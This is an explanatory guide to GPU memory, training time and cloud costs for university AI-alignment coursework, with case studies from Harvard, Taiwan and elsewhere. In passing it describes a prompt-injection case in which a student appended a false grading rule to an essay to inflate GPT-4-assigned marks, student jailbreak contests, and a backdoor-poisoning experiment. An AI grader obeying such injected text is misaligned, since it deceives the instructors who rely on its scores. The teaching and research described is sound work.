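# Compute budgets, cloud credits and remote model access for alignment coursework

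## What alignment exercises need from a computer

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Universities now teach it as a practical subject, in which students test language models, retrain them and examine their internal workings. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens (words or parts of words). Training sets the model's parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Computing with so many numbers at a useful speed requires a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory of its own to hold them.

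Most students do not own a suitable GPU, so the course has to provide access to one. It can use a hosted notebook, a web page that runs a student's code on a provider's machine, sometimes for free. It can also rent machines from a cloud company, apply for time on a university or national computer, or connect to a remote service that keeps a model loaded for many users at once. Each option limits the size of the model and what a student may do to it, so the choice of hardware determines much of the syllabus. These limits can mostly be worked out by multiplication.

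### Outputs, fine-tuning and internals

Many exercises need only a model's outputs. An evaluation asks a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. A refusal test checks whether the model declines harmful requests, and whether rewording them (a "jailbreak") gets past the refusal. Both can be done from any laptop through an API. The student sends text to a provider's server, receives text back and usually pays per token. The schedule of Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, listed several such experiments, including a contest between a red team writing jailbreaks and a blue team studying how the model's responses changed with more reasoning effort. Another experiment used a training algorithm but still needed only the model's benchmark scores, which it used to adjust the odds of 10,000 famous names filling the X in a prompt that began "You are X".

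Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, requires more from a computer. Students fine-tune to build a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would rank them, or to do preference training, which pushes a model towards the answers that raters or a reward model prefer. They also fine-tune to replicate published experiments, often on a smaller model than the original. They usually train an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run under a licence, on a GPU with enough memory for training. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1, and also fine-tuned two open-weight models. Students get less access to the model through such a service. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and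 Goldstein (2026) saved a copy of each open-weight model every five training steps to see when its behaviour changed, but could not do the same for GPT-4o because OpenAI gave them no access to intermediate copies.

The remaining exercises need access to a model's parameters and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into token predictions to show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which ones change the answer. An ordinary API doesn't expose parameters or activations, so students need either an open-weight model on a machine they control or a remote inference service that provides this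 access.

Internals work needs more access than fine-tuning but often less hardware, since the large model only has to run. Saved activations can still take up more storage than people expect. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token, or about 0.26 MB per token at 2 bytes each. A thousand prompts of 100 tokens take up 26 GB if the student saves every activation, and about 0.26 GB if the student saves only those for the last token of each prompt, which is enough for many probes.

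Emergent misalignment is a good running example because studying it can involve every one of these kinds of access. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning models on coding requests whose answers contained unannounced security holes. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Harvard's course made a replication its entrance task, which Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* calls "Homework Zero". The student fine-tunes a model on bad examples, asks it unrelated questions and passes the answers to a second model for grading. An ambitious student can go on to study the model's internals, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They took the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and on aligned answers, and added it to the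 activations of a related model that had not had the bad training. About 2.8 per cent of that model's answers were then misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent when they added a random direction.

If a training set has 6,000 examples, the size of the original code dataset, and each example is 500 tokens long, it contains 3 million tokens. One student might use it to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a T4, the GPU that free hosted notebooks commonly provide. Another might train a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

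### Memory

The memory needed to load a model is its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model of 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB. A T4 GPU has 16 GB in total, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2019), so the model will not run because there is no room left for the activations and a cache of the text so far. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes about 4 GB and fits easily.

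Training needs far more memory, because the GPU must keep several numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) lists them for Adam, the usual optimizer (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). The parameter takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which gives the direction of the change, takes another 2. Adam also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running statistics about past gradients, and each of these three takes 4 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same figure. The 0.5-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 8 GB, half of the T4's memory. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB, more than an A100 has.

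| Parameters | Running at 16 bits | Running at 4 bits | Full training with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | 8 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 6,480 GB |

The last column matches practice fairly well. Drake and Eberstadt used eight 80 GB GPUs, 640 GB in total, to train every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model, for which the rule gives 512 GB. The data company Snowflake puts the starting requirement for Llama 3.1 405B at 6.5 TB. The University of Virginia's *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning* gives a different rule, four times the memory of the model itself. The two rules agree if the model is counted at 4 bytes per parameter, but a student who counts it at 2 bytes will get half the memory that Adam needs.

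Activations take additional memory, which grows with the length of the texts and with the batch size, the number of texts that the GPU processes together. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on texts of about 1,000 tokens, 32 at a time. Its parameters, gradients and optimizer take 24 GB, and its activations take 60 GB. Checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them as needed, which reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds roughly a third more computation. The student can also process a few texts at a time and add up their gradients before each update, which gives the same result as the large batch. The small batch is the first thing to try on the T4, where only 8 GB remains.

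### LoRA and quantization

LoRA reduces the memory needed for training by leaving the original parameters unchanged. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the method as replacing each large matrix W with W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines the number of new parameters. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists 4.7 million at rank 8 for Llama 3 8B, about 0.06 per cent of the model. Only these parameters need gradients and optimizer statistics, so the memory required at 16 bytes per trained parameter is less than 0.1 GB, compared with 128 GB for full training.

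What is left is the frozen model itself, and quantization shrinks that. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, by rounding it to one of a small set of levels and keeping a scaling constant for each block of parameters. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, joined it to LoRA. Their method holds the frozen parameters at 4 bits, converts each matrix back to 16 bits at the moment of use, and passes the gradients through it to the LoRA matrices. Fine-tuning a 65-billion model fell from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which is one professional GPU. (The 780 GB works out at 12 bytes per parameter, as one would expect without Adam's extra 4-byte copy.)

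For Llama 3 8B at rank 8 with four texts per batch, *FinLoRA* reports 31 GB with the model at 16 bits and 8.3 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a T4. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA/QLoRA on NVIDIA GPUs*, a tutorial for the Tunix fine-tuning library, recommends at least 24 GB for the unquantized model and at least 16 GB at 4 bits. Batch size and text length probably explain the differences. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 43 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on one 80 GB card, while full training takes 1,120 GB. The savings are just as large at 405 billion parameters, but the model is still out of reach for most classes. NVIDIA fitted Llama 3.1 405B on two H200 GPUs at 4 bits, but only for inference. Snowflake fine-tuned it on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs by combining LoRA with 8-bit storage, spreading the parameters over the GPUs and moving some of them off the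 GPUs.

A student who is still short of memory will save little by lowering the LoRA rank. Dettmers and colleagues measured memory use while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the LoRA parameters took 26 MB, while the frozen 4-bit model took 5,048 MB. The activation gradients for a single text took 567 MB, which gradient checkpointing reduced to 18 MB.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can give similar or different results, depending on what the class measures. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if it is applied to all the layers and the learning rate (the size of each update) is about ten times higher. A student who copies the learning rate from a full fine-tuning recipe may wrongly conclude that LoRA does not work. But their supervised experiments tracked the training loss, a measure of prediction error, and two models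 with similar loss can behave differently. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the insecure-code data and got 3.4 per cent misaligned answers after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. A class that replicates emergent misalignment with LoRA should therefore be cautious about extending the result to fine-tuning in general. Quantization calls for similar care when students study a model's internals, because rounding the parameters also changes the activations they are measuring.

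### Time

Training takes about 6 × N × T arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models* (2024) divides the 6 operations per parameter per token into 2 for the forward pass through the model, 2 for carrying the error back, and 2 for working out how each parameter should change. LoRA skips nearly all of the last part, so its factor is about 4; Thinking Machines puts the saving at slightly less than a third. T counts every pass over the data, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) states, so a second pass doubles the number of operations. Preference training by reinforcement learning takes more operations per token. The same paper counts one forward pass to generate the model's answers, one through a frozen reference copy, and the usual training step, for a total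 of about 10 × N × T.

A job's running time is its number of operations divided by the speed the GPU actually reaches, which is lower than the speed on its datasheet. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found that training runs on university hardware with default settings took six times as long as datasheet speeds implied, which corresponds to using about 17 per cent of the advertised peak. Specialists do not necessarily do much better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady running in a recent large training run, and 18 per cent once restarts are counted. A utilization of 20 per cent is a sensible planning figure, and the table below assumes it for both students. A well-prepared starter script may achieve more, since Khandelwal and colleagues made training 4.3 times faster on average by searching for better settings.

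| | Student with a T4 | Student with an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and method | 0.5 billion, full training | 7 billion, LoRA at 16 bits |
| Memory before activations | 8 GB | about 14 GB |
| Operations for 3 million tokens | 9 × 10^15 | 8.4 × 10^16 |
| Advertised peak, operations per second | 65 trillion | 310 trillion |
| Speed at 20 per cent utilization | 13 trillion | 62 trillion |
| Training time | about 12 minutes | about 23 minutes |

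If the second student turns on checkpointing, the model runs forward twice for each text, and training takes about 34 minutes instead of 23. The T4 could also train the 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit storage. By the same arithmetic, this would take a little under two hours, but somewhat longer in practice because the GPU has to convert the parameters back to 16 bits each time it uses them.

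Training is therefore quick, and an inefficient script can take longer to generate the answers. A GPU has to read every parameter from memory to generate one token. The T4 reads 300 GB per second, so a 1 GB model writing one answer at a time can produce at most about 300 tokens per second. At that rate, 800 answers of 512 tokens take 23 minutes, twice as long as the training. Generating 50 answers at once cuts this to a minute or two, because each read serves all 50.

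### Tokens and grading

API providers charge per token, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. In this exercise, the main API cost is grading. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions, or 400 per model, with at most 512 tokens in each answer. Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 per model, and Schreiber and Goldstein sampled 720. Suppose the grader reads 1,000 tokens per answer (instructions, question and answer) and writes 50, at prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Grading 800 answers would then cost $1, with 80 cents for reading and 20 cents for writing. If the grader also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each score, the total rises to $3.

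The number of answers the class needs depends on the strength of the effect, which varies a great deal between models and also depends on the training data. At 7 billion parameters, Drake and Eberstadt saw about 2 per cent misaligned answers or fewer after training on insecure code, and about 24 per cent after training on bad medical advice, though the medical figure comes from full fine-tuning, which does not fit on one A100. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports more misalignment from incorrect advice, in every field tested, than from insecure code. In 800 answers, a rate of 24 per cent gives 192 misaligned ones, which is a clear effect. A rate of 2 per cent gives 16, and if an untouched or harmlessly trained model produces 8, the difference could well be luck. Telling 2 per cent from 1 per cent reliably takes about 2,300 answers per model, so bad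 advice is the better training data for a small budget.

A class with a large machine can avoid API fees for grading by running an open-weight model as the judge. Drake and Eberstadt did this with an 80-billion-parameter model, which agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was misaligned for 97.8 per cent of 678 answers. Schreiber and Goldstein asked two commercial graders for scores from 0 to 10 and found only moderate agreement between them. The finer scale may explain the difference, but students should still read a sample of answers themselves, which costs nothing.

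The student could also train through an API, which would charge for the 3 million training tokens. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the API is cheaper than one hour of rental only if it charges less than about 67 cents per million tokens. A student who pays more than that gets access to a stronger, closed model.

### From one run to a class

The budget for a class is the number of students times the runs per student times the cost per run, plus an allowance for failed runs and idle machines.

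Instructors tend to underestimate the number of training runs an exercise needs. One fine-tuned model proves little, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's behaviour. The original experiment was convincing largely because of its controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code in an educational setting produced the effect. Results also vary with the random seed, a number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements of training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open-weight model on good and on bad code with two seeds, and three of the twelve models showed the effect with only one of the seeds. Using two datasets and two seeds takes four runs. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* used five seeds, which is too many for one student, but a class can divide the seeds among its students and pool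 the results.

This estimate assumes that a run takes one hour on an A100, including downloading the model, training it and generating the answers, and that the GPU rents for $2 an hour. That rent is a fairly safe assumption for long bookings, since the price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote for reserving an eight-GPU machine at Amazon for five years comes to about $1.86 per GPU per hour. A class that rents by the hour may pay more. With $1 for grading, a run costs $3, so thirty students with four runs each need $360. A 50 per cent allowance raises this to $540, or $18 per student, well below the $40 that Harvard offered each applicant for the same exercise. If the class uses the 0.5-billion version on a free T4, it pays only for grading, which comes to $120 before the allowance.

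The allowance should be that large because a student who leaves a rented A100 on for twelve hours overnight after finishing work spends $24, more than their whole share of the budget.

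## The case for coursework that runs on free notebooks and laptops

Even at eighteen dollars per student, somebody has to approve the budget, hand out the accounts and pay the difference when a student forgets to switch a machine off. Some instructors avoid this by setting only exercises that students can run for free, on a hosted notebook or their own laptop. They argue that such exercises reach more people, because nobody has to apply for anything or enter a card number, and that they keep working after the course's grant or donation runs out.

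Another argument for free notebooks and laptops is fairness. Reddi (2026) argues in *Building Machine Learning Systems from First Principles* that cloud credits favour well-funded institutions and personal GPUs favour affluent students. Students seem to share this concern. In *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 students on a National Taiwan University course in which GPT-4 graded much of the homework. Over 66 per cent thought it unacceptable to let students try out their work on the grader only if they paid. Fewer objected to a rule that nobody could try it, including a little over half of the engineering and computer science students and about 47 per cent of those in liberal arts. The survey didn't ask about GPUs, but the complaint that some classmates could buy a better mark applies to rented hardware too.

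### What the free services offer

Google Colab is the usual choice. It costs nothing and needs no installation, but Google guarantees little else in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The type of GPU, the total usage allowed and the time before an idle session shuts down all vary. Google does not publish these limits, partly because it keeps changing them. A free session can run for at most 12 hours, "depending on availability and your usage patterns", and a student may get much less. When Chiang and colleagues planned their assignments in 2024, they assumed about one hour of free GPU time.

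Kaggle, Google's data science site, is more predictable. The table gives its terms as of November 2026, according to Sarı's *6 Free Cloud GPUs*.

| | Colab, free tier | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Varies, commonly a T4 | Two T4s with 16 GB each |
| GPU time | Unpublished; about an hour in 2024 | Typically 30 hours a week |
| Longest session | 12 hours, not guaranteed | 12 hours |
| Saved files | In Google Drive | 20 GB |
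| Requirements | Google account | Account with a verified phone number |

Thirty hours a week is generous for coursework. It is enough for about 16 runs of the 7-billion-parameter emergent misalignment experiment, each of which would take a little under two hours on a T4. The quota can change from week to week, and Packt's *Getting the most out of Notebooks* advises checking the current figure in the user's profile. Sessions can also queue at busy times. The University of Notre Dame's *CSE 40657/60657*, a language processing course that pointed its students to Kaggle, noted that the quota renewed on Friday evenings. If that still holds, a Sunday deadline gives students who start late a new quota for the last weekend.

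In July 2025 Google announced a limited number of free one-year subscriptions to Colab Pro, the paid tier of Colab, for students and staff of US universities. The scheme, Colab Pro for Education, no longer accepts new sign-ups. Existing subscribers could keep their free plan until the year ran out, unless they bought a personal plan, which permanently cancelled the free one. An instructor who wrote a course around Colab Pro in the autumn of 2025 therefore can't count on free subscriptions for the next class. Advocates of free coursework have this kind of change in mind.

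The services that supporters of free coursework prefer also change. Kaggle retired one of its GPUs, the P100, on 15 September 2026, the same day that Google Cloud shut it down for paying customers. Software can also stop working on a GPU before the GPU is retired. In *Getting an error while running my code on P100 GPU on Kaggle*, a post on the forum of the PyTorch machine learning library, a user reports that a program which had worked two days earlier now crashed on the P100, though it still ran on Kaggle's T4s. Google Cloud will end support for the T4 on 1 August 2027. Its list of affected services includes Colab Enterprise, the version for businesses, but not free Colab or Kaggle. If those two services move to a newer card with more memory, an exercise designed for 16 GB will still fit. If they offer fewer free GPUs instead, it may not run at all. The claim that free coursework survives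 changes of funding is therefore much safer for exercises that run on a laptop than for those that depend on a hosted notebook.

### Courses designed for small hardware

The Taiwanese course shows how much students can do on the free tier. *Introduction to Generative AI* had 1,028 students in the spring of 2024, about a fifth of them from outside engineering and computer science, and Chiang and colleagues designed the assignments to fit the free Colab quota. Several would suit an alignment course. Students fine-tuned a model to write classical Chinese poems. They then used preference training to make a model favour live-action adaptations of manga, varying the number of examples and of passes over the data to see how its answers changed. For a safety assignment, they gave two 7-billion-parameter models prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, and scored the toxicity of the replies. When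 an assignment might run too long, the staff shortened the material. They had students summarize a seven-minute lecture because a speech recognition model could transcribe it within an hour.

The course also produced an unplanned alignment exercise. About 47 per cent of the students said they had tried to trick the GPT-4 grader into raising their marks. One added a false grading rule to the end of an essay and got 94 points on a ten-point scale, 20 times out of 20. This sort of attack needs no GPU, but it does need a model to attack, and each evaluation cost between 5 and 9 cents. Grading every student once therefore cost between $51 and $93 per assignment. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, paid for up to 50 cents of use per student per day. If every student had used the full allowance, a two-week assignment would have cost the company about $7,200.

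*Bridging Traditional Machine Learning and Large Language Models* (Li, 2025) describes a summer course at Oklahoma Christian University that ran entirely in Colab notebooks so that students would not need their own hardware. The models were DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and a quantized Llama 3.1, whose smallest version has 8 billion. Students compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and saved their progress regularly in case a session ended. They also built chatbots with web interfaces, which other instructors should be careful about copying. Google warns that free sessions often end early when people use them to run a web interface for generating content, because it reserves the free tier mainly for people programming in the notebook itself.

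Reddi's TinyTorch doesn't need a GPU at all. In 20 modules, students write their own version of PyTorch in Python, including the optimizer and finally a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A five-year-old laptop is enough, since the course needs only a dual-core processor, 4 GB of memory and 2 GB of disk space. The datasets also work offline. The students' version is much slower than PyTorch. In Reddi's example, an image-processing layer takes 97 seconds on a batch of pictures that PyTorch processes in 10 milliseconds.

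TinyTorch is good preparation for alignment coursework but can't replace it. A student who has written Adam by hand will know why training takes so much more memory than running a model. But a transformer small enough to train this way, such as Reddi's example with two layers and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, has no refusals to test or values that could be misaligned. To study those, students need a model that somebody else trained at much greater expense.

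Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, probably suits small hardware best. *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a graduate course at Tel Aviv University (Geva and Gottesman, 2025), provides a Colab exercise and a worked solution for each of its first five weeks. After a refresher, the exercises cover probing, reading a model's intermediate representations, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately). Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* also uses a notebook to introduce probing and patching. Many of the field's standard results come from small models. One of the Tel Aviv course's main papers traces how GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, works out which person a sentence refers to.

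In Amsterdam, Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) had every group study the same small model with a different technique and compare findings at a fair in the final week. Carcassi wanted a model small enough for everyone to work with and trained on a simple, well-defined world such as a maze. With a maze, students know roughly what the model should have learned, so they can tell whether a technique has found it, which they could not do with a larger model. The findings may not carry over to large models.

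### Which alignment exercises fit

The sizes below follow from the memory arithmetic for a 16 GB T4. They leave some room for activations.

| Exercise | On a laptop | On one T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks against a hosted chatbot | Any model with free access | Not needed |
| Refusal or toxicity tests | 0.5 billion, slowly | 7 to 8 billion at 4 bits |
| Probes | Any size, using saved activations | 3 billion at 16 bits, 8 billion at 4 bits |
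| Logit lens and activation patching | GPT-2 small | 3 billion at 16 bits |
| Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment | Too slow | 0.5 billion in full, 7 billion with 4-bit LoRA |
| Preference training | Too slow | 1.5 billion with LoRA |

Kaggle's two T4s can run somewhat larger models than one T4 can. As Sarı points out, they do not work as a single 32 GB card, so the student needs software that divides the model between them. An 8-billion-parameter model will then run at its original 16 bits, and students can study its internals without quantization. A 70-billion-parameter model is still too large, even at 4 bits.

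Preference training takes less compute than people often assume. The Taiwanese course uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This method needs no separate reward model, but it compares the model being trained with the original. With LoRA, the student can recover the original by switching off the added matrices, so the GPU holds only one copy. If a class trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pairs of 600 tokens each, with 4 operations per parameter per token for the LoRA training and 2 for the comparison, one pass takes 5.4 × 10^15 operations, or about seven minutes on a T4 at 20 per cent utilization.

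The simplest way to fit an exercise into Colab's hour is to use a smaller dataset. The 7-billion-parameter emergent misalignment run takes longer than that with 6,000 examples, but would take about 36 minutes with 2,000. The instructor should try the shorter run before class, because using fewer examples may weaken the effect students are supposed to find.

Colab sessions can also end without warning, and the files on the machine are lost when they do, so the training script should save its progress to Google Drive every few minutes. This is another reason to use LoRA, which makes the saved files much smaller. The trained parameters and optimizer records needed to resume a run take up less than 0.1 GB for a rank-8 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, but about 7 GB for full training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Google also warns that Drive may fail to connect once its top folder holds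 more than about 10,000 items. A student who saves activations in a separate file for each prompt could reach that number in one afternoon.

Students can train probes without a GPU if the instructor runs the model once and hands out the activations. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the last-token activations of 10,000 prompts take up about 82 MB, and a laptop can easily train a probe on them. Students can use the saved file to find out whether the model's activations encode the truth of a statement, but to find out whether the model uses that information, they have to change the activations and run the model again.

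Finally, students can save GPU time by keeping the GPU off while they write and debug code. Much of a notebook session goes to reading error messages, which doesn't require a GPU. Kaggle lets users edit and test their code with the GPU off, then switch it on for a single run from top to bottom, according to a post on NVIDIA's developer site. Google gives Colab users similar advice. A student can find most bugs by running the smallest available model on ten examples.

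Grading is harder to do for free. A class that cannot pay for an API to judge its emergent misalignment answers could run an 8-billion-parameter judge on the same T4. Reading 800 answers of 1,000 tokens each, instructions included, would take about 16 minutes, which is a good part of Colab's hour but hardly matters on Kaggle. A judge of that size will make more mistakes than a large one, so students would have to check more of its scores by hand. The class could also use a measurement that needs no judge, such as multiple-choice questions.

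### How well it works in practice

The most useful test comes from a course with slightly more than the free tier. *Which course?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an undergraduate class on discourse and text generation at the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2025. The only computing the staff could offer was Colab Pro for Education. They concluded that this was enough for most students, but that some assignments and projects would have benefited from models too large to run on it. They now recommend giving students computing time or API credits. Many students also worried about how long the experiments took.

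This supports the case for free coursework up to a point. Three assignments and a final project worked for most of a mixed class of linguists and computer scientists. Of the 26 students, 19 answered an anonymous survey, and 95 per cent of those were satisfied with the course. The complaint about time was also partly about prompt engineering (rewording the input until the model does what one wants), which a faster GPU doesn't speed up much. But these students had Colab Pro, the paid tier. A class on free Colab will have less compute, so it would be unwise to expect the free tier to do better. Students in Li's course in Oklahoma hit the limits of free Colab when they worked with larger models and datasets.

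The kind of work that suffered matters more than the number of students affected. One of the Austin assignments asked how performance changed with model size, but small hardware can't run the larger models needed for that comparison. The later assignments also allowed large commercial models, but the course had no API credits to give students. Projects have the same problem. An instructor can shrink an assignment in advance, but a student with a good question about a 70-billion-parameter model has to drop it or find the money. Free hardware therefore suits the weekly exercises in an alignment course better than its final projects.

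Defenders of small hardware reply that students learn from having limited compute. Researchers never have as much as they would like, and students who have to fit an experiment into an hour learn to plan it. Reddi makes TinyTorch slow on purpose, on the theory that students understand an optimization better after working without it. In Oklahoma, Li found that students had to be taught to manage limited resources to finish their projects.

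That is plausible, but none of these courses has shown it. Li's evidence is student feedback and the instructor's own impressions, with no comparison group. The Austin survey measured how much students thought they had learned and did not test them. Reddi says that the teaching benefits of TinyTorch still need controlled classroom studies, and concedes that its students cannot try many designs or settings quickly. That limitation matters a good deal in alignment, where much of the skill lies in rerunning experiments with something changed.

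Limited compute could even teach students to cut the wrong things. At 0.5 billion parameters, each of the four emergent misalignment runs takes about 15 minutes, including generating the answers, so together they use up Colab's hour before any grading. A student who is short of time will probably drop the harmless dataset or the second seed, since the first run already gives a result to write up, and then can't tell whether that result was luck. Instructors can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in the assignment and letting students use smaller models and shorter texts instead.

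## The case for paying per use: course budgets and cloud credits

Coursework needs a powerful GPU for only a few hours, so renting one costs little per student. *RunPod GPU rental pricing* (2026), a price tracker, lists an 80 GB A100 from the rental company Runpod at $1.39 an hour in June 2026, or about $14 for ten hours. At that price, a student has less reason to drop the second random seed from an experiment.

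People who favour paying per use mostly value the experiments it lets a class attempt. For ten hours, each student has the kind of hardware that many researchers use, so the instructor can assign a recent paper without shrinking its experiment to fit in 16 GB of memory. Every student gets the same machine, whatever laptop they own, and the university has no hardware to maintain.

### Harvard's CS 2881R

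Compute limits can restrict enrolment even in a well-funded alignment course such as Harvard's CS 2881R, which Boaz Barak first taught in autumn 2025. Barak had warned on Windows on Theory that the course would cap enrolment, partly because of these limits and partly to keep discussion manageable. The staff received 274 interest forms and chose among the applicants by background, interest and their scores on Homework Zero, the emergent misalignment replication. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the class had about 70 students, half of them experienced undergraduates, with one professor and four teaching assistants.

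Most of the graded work was replication. Homework Zero followed *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), which made emergent misalignment much easier to see. Its small models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent in earlier work. For the midterm mini-project, students recreated one of five papers with a small variation, such as testing the result on another model or dataset. For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or investigate an open question, and they had to produce a poster and a paper of 5 to 10 pages.

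Rinberg likes replication partly because a grader can quickly check a recreated headline figure, even though producing it takes real work. Rinberg also thinks universities are well placed to find out how robust published safety results are, since many papers in the field amount to "we tried a thing and it worked."

Barak reimbursed up to about $50 per group for the mini-project and $500 per final project. The roughly 23 final projects could have cost at most about $11,500. The same number of mini-project groups would add $1,150, bringing the combined maximum to about $180 per student, though most students used much less. Homework Zero could have cost $10,960, nearly as much as the final projects, if all 274 people who filled in the form had claimed the full $40.

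The low spending is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the students had all the compute they wanted. Some may have chosen smaller experiments because they had to pay first and claim the money back. They also had only about a month for the final project. Reimbursements were not the only support, since one student thanked Barak for OpenAI credits in the official course evaluation (Harvard, 2025).

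In that evaluation, 24 of the 32 students who rated the assignments called them very good or excellent. Several wanted more projects like these. The complaints were about late instructions and too little time, which a larger budget would not have fixed. Barak taught the course again the following autumn (Barak, 2026).

### What the money bought

The clearest case for a compute budget in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) is a project on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. An attacker can create one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The group fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 poisoning rates, and estimated that the backdoor reached 50 per cent activation when 3.6 per cent of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others, which a group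 with the budget for only one run per setting would have missed.

If each run took an hour on an A100, all 175 would cost about $243 at the June 2026 price, half of the project's allowance. A free Kaggle account allows about 16 runs of a similar size a week, so one student would need eleven weeks. Three students who pooled their accounts would need just under four weeks, nearly the whole project period, which would leave no time to fix a mistake.

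Other groups needed access to several commercial models. One group used responses to 4,410 prompts to train a classifier to tell which of seven major models had written a text. The classifier was right 89 per cent of the time. If all seven models answered every prompt in 300 tokens, they would write about 9.3 million tokens, which would cost about $46 at $5 per million. Another group used four frontier models to reproduce a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, then tested three ways to make the models less likely to confirm the delusions. The best one reduced confirmations by 47 per cent.

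A group working on jailbreaks compared Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The models with 1 to 4 billion parameters remained vulnerable to the attack, and those with 12 billion or more resisted it. Like the Austin assignment on model size, this comparison needs more than a T4. A class that tested only the small models could easily have concluded that the attack works on the whole Gemma 3 family.

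Some good projects needed no money. One group used Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce an Anthropic result in which a model sometimes detects that a researcher has inserted a concept into its activations. The students got a 20 per cent success rate and found the effect fragile when they changed the prompt. That experiment could run on Kaggle's free GPUs. Harvard does not list what each group spent, but the money seems to have gone more on repeated runs, medium-sized models and API access than on very large models.

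### A course with fixed labs

The best cost figures for weekly labs come from a course outside alignment. *GPU Programming for AI Workflow Development on AWS SageMaker* (Srinivasan, Alabsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at Bowie State University in Maryland, which about 39 students took across two semesters. They rented GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and worked in its SageMaker notebooks. A machine with one GPU cost about $1.26 per student per hour, and machines with up to three averaged $2.31. Students typically used 40 to 45 hours in a semester, for a total of $50 to $60 per student. They could ask for more, up to $100 each, but nobody did.

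The staff used a National Science Foundation grant to buy the credits, so they did not have to maintain a computing cluster on campus. They had considered Colab, but it provides only one GPU per session and some of their labs needed several.

An alignment instructor can budget roughly $50 to $60 for a term of labs, though this total leaves out AWS Educate, a free teaching service that the course used for some assessments. The figure is a poor guide to what students spend on projects when they choose their own research questions, because the staff had designed most of the work in advance and group projects took less than two hours of GPU time on average. Harvard's $500 per project is a safer limit for such projects.

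Renting also takes class time. In autumn 2024, Bowie State's students had little confidence at midterm that they could configure a group of GPUs, partly because the machines had to be on the same private network. Their confidence improved after the staff automated the setup. An alignment course should automate it before the first class, since students learn nothing about alignment from configuring networks.

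### The price of the worked exercise

Suppose 60 students replicate emergent misalignment in 20 groups of three. As before, each group fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model four times with LoRA. Each run takes an hour on an A100 and costs $1 to grade at the same assumed API prices.

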